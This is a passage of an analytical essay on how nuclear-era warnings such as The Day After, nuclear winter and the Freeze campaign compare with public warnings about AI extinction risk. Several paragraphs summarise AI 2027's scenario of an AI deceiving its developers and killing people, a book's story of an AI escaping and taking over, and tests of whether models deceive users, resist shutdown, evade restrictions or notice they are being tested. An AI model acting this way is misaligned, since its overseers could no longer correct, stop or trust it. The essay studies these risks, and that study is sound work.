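The film might have mattered through its effect on Reagan, even if it changed few votes. Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, writes that it "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* more cautiously connects it to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The media scholar David Craig (2023) makes the fullest case in an article also titled *The Day After*. He argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

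Reagan saw the film six weeks before the public did. Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with ending the Cold War usually quote only that line. Three sentences later, he wrote that his own reaction was that the country must "do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. He already believed this, as did most of his critics on the right.

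In a second *Diary Entry* (1983), for 18 November, Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would take it over and say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". But on the same day he and Shultz discussed setting up channels to Moscow, because he thought the Soviet leaders were so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to reassure them. He also attended a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war.

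| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1982 | Reagan says on the radio that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought |
| March 1983 | He announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles |
| 10 October 1983 | He watches the film at Camp David |
| 11 November 1983 | He tells the Japanese parliament of his dream that nuclear weapons will be banished from the earth |
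| 18 November 1983 | He discusses channels to Moscow and hears the war-plan briefing |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 23 November 1983 | The first Pershing missiles arrive in West Germany |
| January 1984 | He gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| December 1987 | He and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

The dates rule out the strongest claims about the film's influence. Reagan had rejected the idea of winning a nuclear war 18 months before he saw it, and he had already announced the missile shield. The deployment that the Freeze most wanted to stop went ahead on schedule, as Craig acknowledges. The treaty came four years later, after a Soviet leader who wanted one had taken office.

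The weaker claim that the film helped soften Reagan's tone towards Moscow is harder to dismiss, because his tone did soften within a few months. But other events could also explain the change. In September the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner. In early November a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet commanders, who thought it might be cover for a real attack. Reagan was also about to run for re-election. He had asked for the war-plan briefing in October 1981, so the film did not prompt it. The film may have made the briefing more disturbing, since in a later account that Craig quotes, Reagan said that the sequence of events in the briefing resembled the film's.

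The film probably gave Reagan a clearer picture of something he already feared, at a time when other events were also frightening him. Nothing in his diary shows that it changed a decision. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 20 November, the day of the broadcast, records that his wife left for Phoenix that morning, that he felt lonesome, and that he watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood* in the afternoon.

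### Scenarios and films about AI

The best-known AI scenario is "AI 2027", which a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company roughly month by month.

1. The company builds AI systems that take over most of its own research, which makes progress much faster.
2. Chinese spies steal one of the systems, and the race between the two countries tightens.
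3. The company's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them.
4. A small committee has to decide whether to keep going or slow down.

The story then has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, but this leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

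This detail helps readers imagine how things might go wrong, but it also makes the story more convincing than it should be. A story with more steps is less likely to come true as told, since every step has to happen. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11 per cent. Yet people tend to find a more detailed story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Readers also remember the year in the story's title, even though Kokotajlo's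 group warned them that their own median forecasts were somewhat later than the story's dates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI try to avoid this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They claim to know the outcome but not the path to it, much as someone playing chess against a far stronger program can predict losing without predicting the moves. The book includes a story of an AI that escapes and takes over, but they present it as only one of many possibilities. This makes their warning harder to refute by disputing a detail, but also harder to test, because only the catastrophe itself would show that they were right. They call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

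Neither work has been studied nearly as much as *The Day After*. The book was a bestseller and a video version of "AI 2027" has had millions of views, but those numbers only measure how many people came across them. Nobody appears to have published a survey of readers before and after, and the opinion polls are no substitute. "AI 2027" came out between YouGov's surveys of March and June 2025, and concern about extinction was somewhat higher in the second. That increase is weak evidence that the scenario had an effect, because most of the people surveyed had probably never heard of it, and concern had been higher still two years before it was published.

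There is slightly better evidence that "AI 2027" reached someone in power. In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development if it began to look dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not do the same. He may well have thought so before reading the scenario, and its Chinese spies would not have changed his mind. Like Reagan, he could take the danger seriously and still conclude that his own side had to stay strong.

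The nuclear story has also reached AI researchers directly. Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) covers Szilard's attempts at secrecy, Bohr's plea for openness and the work at Los Alamos. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who spent time at Anthropic in 2023, reported that the book was popular among its employees and that some of them compared themselves to Oppenheimer. That July, Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* brought the comparison to a wider audience. Nolan said in interviews that AI researchers had told him they were having their own "Oppenheimer moment".

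How researchers use the comparison is unclear, and nobody seems to have surveyed them about it. Readers of Rhodes's book can conclude that scientists should think about the consequences early, or that brilliant people in a hurry can do something extraordinary and it is better to be among them. *Oppenheimer* also allows both conclusions. It shows the excitement of the first test at length and never shows Hiroshima. The book and the film have clearly given people in AI shared characters and scenes to use in their arguments, but these don't settle whether to stop the work.

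The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reached American cinemas in March 2026. In it, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people who fear AI, people who welcome it and the heads of AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. The film's effect on audiences is also unmeasured. Researchers could learn more from the next such film than their predecessors did in 1983 by paying a randomly chosen half of a sample to watch it before most people have heard of it.

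### A shared evening and a ruined city

In 1983 most Americans watching television had only three networks to choose from, which gave *The Day After* a shared audience that no film about AI is likely to have. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) reports Craig's view that a fictional drama could reach people who did not watch news programmes about the arms race. People also watched together. The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'* describes four viewing rooms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a church in Kansas City, Kansas, where more than 100 people stayed to talk. By Monday people could assume that others had seen the film or at least heard about it. Much of its influence seems to have come through people talking about it, which is presumably why it also affected those who had not watched.

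Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached about as many people in a night as *The Day After* did, but the two figures measure very different kinds of exposure. Reading a post takes a minute, its readers are scattered around the world, and recommendation systems show it mostly to people who already follow such subjects. A post does not usually lead to a discussion at a church. News coverage made up for some of this in Coxon's case, and a warning about AI probably needs such coverage to reach people who are not looking for it. The divided audience does help those who issue warnings in one way, because a government can no longer put its secretary of state in front of the whole audience as soon as the warning ends.

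The larger difficulty is that an AI catastrophe may offer little to film. Meyer could show a real city that viewers knew burning, and *Threads* could do the same with Sheffield. Loss of control over an AI system might look like an office where everything is going well. "AI 2027" is mostly meetings, memos and charts, with very little space given to the deaths. A film-maker who wants something more visual will be tempted to use armed robots, but viewers have seen those in *The Terminator* and know they are fiction.

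*Dr. Strangelove* may be a better model for a film about AI risk than *The Day After*. Most of it takes place in a conference room, an office and an aircraft, and it shows how people who each follow the rules can cause a disaster that none of them can call off. A film about an AI company could tell that story without any explosions. It would also direct attention to the people who could still decide differently, whereas the characters in *The Day After* have no say in what happens to them.

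## Catastrophes known only from models and expert judgement

Hiroshima showed directly that an atomic bomb can destroy a city. But nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so the claim that one would freeze crops in countries that took no part rests on a calculation. That calculation starts from things people have measured, such as how much soot burning wood gives off. The claim that AI has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of ending humanity has weaker support, because it rests on informed people's judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

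An actual event is the strongest evidence of danger, but it can also mislead. Both bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 exploded high in the air, which is one reason few people understood fallout until the hydrogen-bomb tests. A calculation can leave out something important or start from a wrong number, though other scientists can find the mistake. When an expert judgement is wrong, there may be no way to tell which part was at fault.

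### From burning cities to a cold summer

Scientists came across the possibility of nuclear winter while studying other effects of nuclear war. In the early 1980s the editors of the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. He and John Birks first studied the ozone layer and found that it would suffer little damage, because the superpowers had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones that would send less nitrogen oxide into the upper atmosphere. Martin (1988) recounts in *Nuclear winter* that they then happened to think about smoke. Quick calculations showed that it could darken the sky at noon. By then governments had been planning for nuclear war for more than 35 years.

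Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, soon known by their initials as TTAPS, worked out how smoke from a nuclear war would affect temperatures. Sagan had seen a similar effect on Mars. According to Powell, the Mariner spacecraft arrived there in 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm, when the air was warmer than usual and the ground much colder.

1. Warheads set fire to cities and oil refineries. One 400-kiloton explosion can burn up to 300 to 500 square kilometres.
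2. The fires turn part of the wood, oil, plastic and asphalt into black soot.
3. Rain washes some of the soot out on its way up. Sunlight heats the rest, which warms the air around it and rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, where soot can stay for years.
4. The soot spreads around the hemisphere. It absorbs sunlight but lets much of the ground's own heat escape into space.
5. The land cools and crops fail.

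The group's paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. It estimated that in many wars of several thousand megatons, daylight would fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could reach −15 to −25°C. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that in the main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, the land would be at about −20°C a month later and colder than normal for 300 days. The group also estimated that exploding only 100 megatons over major city centres could bring months of frost.

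These figures came from a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air under annual average sunlight and leaves out the winds that carry warmth inland from the sea. The authors discussed the moderating effect of the oceans in their text, but most readers looked at the tables and the summary, which gave the extreme results for land.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and oceans, and found much less cooling. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider 1986, in *Foreign Affairs*) gave the most apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability". They thought "nuclear autumn" a better name for the likely effects, but did not accept that this refuted the basic idea. A nuclear autumn could still cause famine. Resources for the Future's *Thoughts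 on Nuclear Winter* reports that the geographer Gilbert White pointed out at a 1985 symposium that a single day of freezing temperatures could wipe out Japan's rice crop.

### Parade before Science

The TTAPS group did get some scientific review. It presented its results to other scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, and their comments were useful. According to the climate modeller Michael MacCracken, whom Martin cites, the group corrected its smoke density by a factor of two and halved its main scenario from 10,000 megatons to 5,000, and the two changes cancelled out.

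The public heard about nuclear winter almost eight weeks before *Science* published the paper. On 30 October, three weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement with a circulation of about 30 million. A box in the article suggested that readers write to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. According to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, Sagan told a Washington conference the next day that he wished he were telling "only a ghost story". A public relations firm, Porter Novelli, promoted the conference, recruited artists to paint the darkened Earth and set up a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. The timing was also lucky. One of the people involved in the publicity, quoted in Reason's hostile account *Nuclear Winter* (1985), said that reporters had just come back from the American invasion of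 Grenada without much to write about.

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) proposed cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that level at between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

Critics attacked both the science and Sagan's motives. Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer", but argued that the effects were uncertain, not impossible. Critics with no weapons laboratory to defend were also harsh. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Russell Seitz quotes Emanuel and Rathjens in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*,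 his 1986 attack on the theory in the *Wall Street Journal*, began with Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims.

Sagan's standard was a good one, and two of the claims fell short of it. One was the 100-megaton war, which assumed 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities but was easy to mistake for any war of that size, or for 100 bombs on 100 cities. Martin thinks that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. The other was human extinction, which a companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others raised in its summary and conclusion without explaining how everyone would die. Martin offers Tasmania as a counterexample because it is a southern island with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep.

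Martin finds that both sides mostly repeated positions they had taken in earlier environmental disputes. Ehrlich had long warned that nature was fragile, and John Maddox, the sceptical editor of *Nature*, had long attacked prophets of environmental doom. Their earlier positions don't show that either was wrong, but since the critics had leanings too, Sagan's politics are a poor reason to dismiss his calculations.

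The early publicity probably lost the group some credibility among scientists. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, some resented Sagan for using his fame for advocacy. The publicity also gave officials an excuse to ignore the work. But the attention helped get the claims checked. Congress held hearings and ordered the Defense Department to report on the subject, and by the early 1990s researchers in four countries had completed eleven comprehensive studies. Scouras and colleagues attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and count the mixture of science and politics among several lesser causes.

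The early publicity would have been a smaller scandal if the boldest claims had held up, so the timing of the *Parade* article seems to have mattered less than what Sagan's side claimed about thresholds and extinction. The publicity also did not produce the policy Sagan wanted. Reagan used nuclear winter to argue for his missile shield, and the Defense Department concluded in 1985 that the prospect of nuclear winter only strengthened the case for preventing war through existing policy.

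### What survived

| Claim in 1983 | Later findings |
|---|---|
| Large amounts of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth | Studies largely agree |
| Land temperatures would reach −15 to −25°C | By 1990, models gave an average summer cooling of 10 to 20°C in northern mid-latitudes |
| About 100 megatons on cities would be enough | Later researchers discounted or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold |
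| Humanity might die out | The 1983 papers did not explain how, and later work has concentrated on famine |

The 1990 figures come from the TTAPS group itself. In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues described the changes in predicted effects as "relatively minor". That is generous, because a fall from an ordinary yearly average of about 13°C to −20°C is a cooling of 33 degrees. But they still found local cooling of up to 35°C. They had overestimated the timber in cities by a factor of two or three, and underestimated the soot from each tonne of fuel by a factor of five or six. A sceptic may wonder whether these errors offset each other by luck.

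Interest revived in 2007, when scientists used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C for several years and get 10 per cent less rain and snow. They also found that a large war between the United States and Russia would cool the world by 7 to 8°C. These averages include the oceans, which cool slowly, so they can't be compared directly with the 1983 figures for land.

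In 2018 a Los Alamos team modelled the same war between India and Pakistan, using the same climate model as one of the earlier studies, and found no nuclear winter. The results differed because the fire in the Los Alamos simulation sent much less soot to high altitudes. Critics replied that a dense city has more to burn and could produce a firestorm, in which winds rush inwards and feed a single column of rising smoke. A 2020 Livermore study found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier studies had.

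Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, thinks such disagreements follow institutional interests, with university scientists finding severe cooling and weapons laboratories playing it down. The laboratories do benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, which gives his explanation some support. But Livermore also designs weapons, and its result does not fit this pattern well.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is a review ordered by Congress. It did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the rival studies. The committee noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than a war could now involve. It proposed that researchers model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. Uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the effects on harvests.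 The committee judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how cities would burn and how people would respond.

The core finding has therefore survived in conditional form: if a great deal of soot reaches the stratosphere, the Earth will cool dangerously. Researchers still dispute whether a particular war would put that much there. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

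### Eighty-five seconds to midnight

The Doomsday Clock is set by judgement, not by a calculation of this kind. It first appeared on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight, because the artist Martyl Langsdorf thought the hands looked good there. The magazine's Science and Security Board now sets it each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

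On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands move according to whether people have taken steps to address threats to civilisation. The new setting means the board thought the world was handling those threats worse than a year earlier. The setting is not a date or a probability, so the move from 89 to 85 does not mean the risk rose by 4 or 5 per cent.

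Comparisons across decades are even less reliable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) contrasts the 85 seconds with the 12 minutes the Clock showed after the Cuban missile crisis. The Clock stood at seven minutes during the crisis, which ended before anyone moved the hands, and the *Bulletin* moved it back to 12 after the test ban treaty of 1963. Anyone who treats the Clock as a measure of probability must believe that January 2026 was more dangerous than October 1962. The Clock also covers more than it did then, because the board now considers climate change, biology and AI.

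The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treated AI as one of several "disruptive technologies" when it set the Doomsday Clock in 2026. Its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), discusses AI models that make things up, the possible design of new pathogens, military command systems and disinformation, and criticises the American government for revoking an earlier order on AI safety. The statement does not mention loss of control or extinction from AI, so the Clock is weak support for warnings about either. The magazine also describes its work as resting on the belief that "because humans created them, we can control them", which people who fear loss of control doubt.

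### Estimates of extinction from AI

People who estimate AI extinction risk usually give their own probability, and researchers have collected many of these. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions.

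| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Other researchers in the same survey | The chance that this happens because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

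Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates are at or above all of these medians. The 20 per cent at the top of Hinton's range is about fifty times the superforecasters' estimate, although the questions were not identical. The surveys also predate the AI systems and incidents of 2026.

The first two rows of the table cannot both be right, because extinction caused by a failure to control AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two questions, and the more specific wording seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the median, the median is an imprecise estimate.

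Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest mostly on arguments about how hard alignment is, how fast AI is improving and how competitors behave, because there are no past cases to count. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to study its risks, which would raise the average estimate among specialists.

The institute later compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with events. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But people who did better on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction, so a good forecasting record does not settle whose estimate of that risk is right.

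### Four probabilities multiplied

Some estimates break the danger into steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps and got about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By the following year he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

A shorter version with invented numbers shows how easily such a result moves. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

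| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work by 2050 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| It pursues goals that nobody intended, and tests miss this | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| People fail to correct or stop it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The result is extinction or a permanent collapse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All four | 1.7% | 4.8% | 10.8% |

Each step differs from the middle column by at most 10 percentage points, yet the highest result is more than six times the lowest. Two sensible people could disagree only slightly about each step and end up on opposite sides of a policy debate. Some of their differences would cancel out if they were independent, but somebody who thinks alignment is hard will probably also doubt that people could stop a misaligned system, so the differences tend to add up. The calculation also leaves out other routes to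 catastrophe, such as misuse, which would make the total risk higher.

### What could correct the estimates

Nuclear winter also depends on a chain of uncertain quantities, but scientists can measure some of them. They have burned stacks of wood and weighed the soot. Small, well-ventilated stacks turned up to 0.4 per cent of their mass into soot, and larger ones with less air produced as much as 3 per cent. The air supply matters because a fire in a collapsing office block is short of air.

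Large fires have tested other steps in the nuclear-winter theory. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it rose high enough to spread further. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise roughly another ten kilometres, as the theory predicts. These cases narrow the dispute but don't settle it, because neither involved a burning city.

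Researchers have corrected the theory without a war to test it, sometimes lowering the expected damage and sometimes raising it. Jonathan Schell based much of his case that nuclear war could cause human extinction on damage to the ozone layer, just as smaller warheads were making that damage less likely. By 1990, Turco and colleagues had found that soot could also severely damage the ozone layer.

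Researchers can test whether current AI models deceive their users, resist shutdown or work around restrictions. These tests mainly provide evidence about the second step in the table. They are less informative when a model can detect that it is being tested, and a reassuring result for today's models may not hold for much more capable ones. No experiment can safely show whether people could stop a superintelligence.

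The Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss the question for about two months, to find evidence that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but even an answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups. The scientists at Los Alamos and their critics, by contrast, know that they disagree about fuel and firestorms, and can study both.

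### Whether to use such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past house fires and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the estimates mostly reflect how the forecasters feel. Reporting such an estimate to a decimal place makes an opinion look like a measurement. The wording effect in Grace's survey supports their argument.

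The usual argument for estimating these risks is that governments have to decide anyway. A minister who permits a new system but refuses to estimate its risk has still acted as if the risk were acceptable. Stating a number at least lets other people see the assumption and argue with it. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it does not make any particular estimate accurate.

A government may not need a very accurate risk estimate to make a decision. With the invented figures above, a safety measure that is worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk is worthwhile in all three columns. If a measure is worthwhile only above 5 per cent, the decision depends on whose estimate is right, and a government should not treat the middle column as settled. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether the risk is high or low.

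Much of the argument is also about the burden of proof. Martin noticed in 1988 that the scientists who warned of nuclear winter tried to show that the worst could happen, while their critics wanted to know what was most likely. Both questions are reasonable, and people who argue about AI often answer different questions too. A doubtful reader can more easily see where they disagree with a warning if it includes the probability of each step and which step would change with new evidence.

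## Mass movements: what they demanded, what they won and why they faded

A mass movement needs a demand that people can support without first settling questions a town meeting can't judge, such as how much soot a burning city would send into the stratosphere. The Freeze had such a demand, and between 1980 and 1984 it involved more Americans than any earlier campaign against nuclear weapons. Admirers and critics disagree about whether it helped to end the arms race or changed nothing, partly because a movement can succeed in at least four ways and they are measuring different ones.

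1. It can get attention, so that people think and talk about the issue.
2. It can win majority support for its demand.
3. It can make a government change course.
4. It can make the danger smaller.

None of these guarantees the next. The campaign against fallout, for instance, helped change what governments did in 1963, but the arsenals kept growing.

### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg began as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a complete test ban had failed because Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow would allow three, and she wondered why they hadn't settled on five. By 1979 she was studying military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and speaking to peace groups, several of which wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. According to Wittner's *The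 Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that December that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She had also wanted the groups to campaign against military intervention abroad, but dropped that idea before the speech.

Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. People could vote for it without learning the difference between a warhead and a launcher. Nobody had to decide which side should cut more, because both would stop where they were. Since the Soviet Union would have to stop too, opponents could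 not use the argument that had hurt Adlai Stevenson in 1956.

Forsberg and her colleagues planned to win over peace groups first, then larger organisations, then the general public, before entering elections. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts didn't wait and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, on the same day that Ronald Reagan won the presidency. The campaign's leaders later put their headquarters in St. Louis because they did not want to look like an East Coast peace group. In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered the freeze voted for it.

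The wording was only one reason for this growth. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* also attributes it to the stalled arms talks, the rising defence budget and the Reagan administration's early statements about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. The sociologist Stephen Klineberg told *Time* that Reagan had "terrified not only the Russians, but the Americans too". Even a simple proposal might have won little support under a president who sounded more cautious.

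### What doctors added

In the 1950s, health professionals helped plan for nuclear war, and Boyer describes some who insisted that it would not be so bad with enough preparation. Physicians for Social Responsibility, founded by Boston doctors in 1961 and revived with Helen Caldicott's help in the late 1970s, set out to destroy that belief. Its members described an attack on the city where they were speaking, then counted the hospital beds. One large bomb could leave tens of thousands of people with severe burns, and the whole country had at most about 2,000 beds for such patients. Since doctors could not treat the victims, they argued, they had a duty to help prevent the war, as they would with an incurable epidemic. Caldicott showed slides depicting the arms race as a disease spreading across the world.

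The doctors made better use of their expertise than the atomic scientists did in much of their campaign. Doctors knew how many burn patients a hospital could treat, while physicists had no special knowledge of what Stalin would accept. Doctors could also refuse to take part in preparations for war. When the Defense Department asked civilian hospitals to reserve 50,000 beds for casualties of a large war abroad, some declined because they thought the plan made nuclear war look manageable.

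In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov, who treated the Kremlin's leaders, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The award caused a row because Chazov had signed a 1973 letter denouncing the dissident Andrei Sakharov. Like the Soviet members of Pugwash, the group's Soviet members could not criticise their government freely, but they had access to its leaders.

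### A million people and a two-vote defeat

On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York against the arms race. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* called it the largest demonstration in the nation's history. Campaigners also delivered more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. By November 1983 the freeze had the endorsement of more than 370 city councils, one or both houses of 23 state legislatures, most of the large churches and the main federation of trade unions.

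The results in Congress were much less clear. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and House members introduced an identical one. That August the House rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202, after heavy pressure from the White House. In May 1983 it passed a version by 278 to 149, but opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would end the freeze if the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on reductions within a set period. The Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 votes to 40.

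Even the original resolution would not have stopped any missiles, because it only expressed the opinion of Congress and left the two governments to "decide when and how" to freeze. Some members voted for it and also for the MX, a new American missile with ten warheads. Campaigners noticed this, and from December 1983 they instead asked Congress to cut off money for particular tests and missiles as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. This would have had a real effect, and their support in Congress shrank. The earlier majority had been so large partly because members risked little by voting for the resolution.

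The movement did have some influence on spending. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits it with the December 1982 vote in which Congress refused to pay for immediate production of the MX missile, and says no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapon before. But Congress released the money the following year, and the government eventually deployed 50 missiles, half the number Reagan had wanted.

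### How firm the support was

The freeze never became policy, although eleven polls in 1982 and 1983 found that, on average, about 72 per cent of Americans supported it. This did not fit the pattern in Graham's study of nuclear opinion between 1945 and 1980. He found that support of 60 to 69 per cent usually influences policy, even against powerful officials, and that support of 70 to 79 per cent "causes" the political system to act.

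Support for a nuclear freeze was weaker than it looked. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* describes a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 per cent supported a freeze at present levels, but only 30 per cent would support one that gave the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength. Reagan was telling the public that the Soviet Union already had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. People who believed him could therefore oppose an actual freeze even if they liked the idea.

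Overpeck reports that about as many Americans doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze as supported one. These views can be compatible, since a person who distrusts the other side can sensibly want an agreement with inspections. Smith found the same combination over a longer period in surveys by the National Opinion Research Center. Americans became more hostile to the Soviet Union during the 1970s and early 1980s, while support for a major effort to reach nuclear agreements with it rose from 58 per cent in 1975 to 71 per cent in 1984.

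The 42-point drop in the New York Times/CBS poll is probably the best available guide to how far American support for slowing AI could fall once opponents bring up China. Pollsters could test this directly by asking half a sample about a slowdown and the other half about a slowdown that let China catch up.

Experts also objected to the freeze. Some supporters of earlier arms treaties thought it would take years to negotiate, despite its simple wording. Inspectors could detect a missile test from a distance, but they would find it much harder to know what a factory was making. Many aircraft could also carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. Forsberg suggested ways to address these problems, but the campaign never produced an authoritative, detailed text. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze a "false answer to the very real problems of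 nuclear weapons".

### Reagan attacks the movement, then answers the fear

Reagan's officials took the freeze seriously. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf quotes David Gergen, then the White House communications director, as saying that many of them saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group drawn from the CIA, the military and other departments, and sent its members around the country to speak against the freeze.

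In October 1982 Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. In November he said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate and sustain the movement. Forsberg replied, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, that Reagan seemed to rely mainly on a *Reader's Digest* article and had accused the Soviets only of trying to infiltrate the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled the movement.

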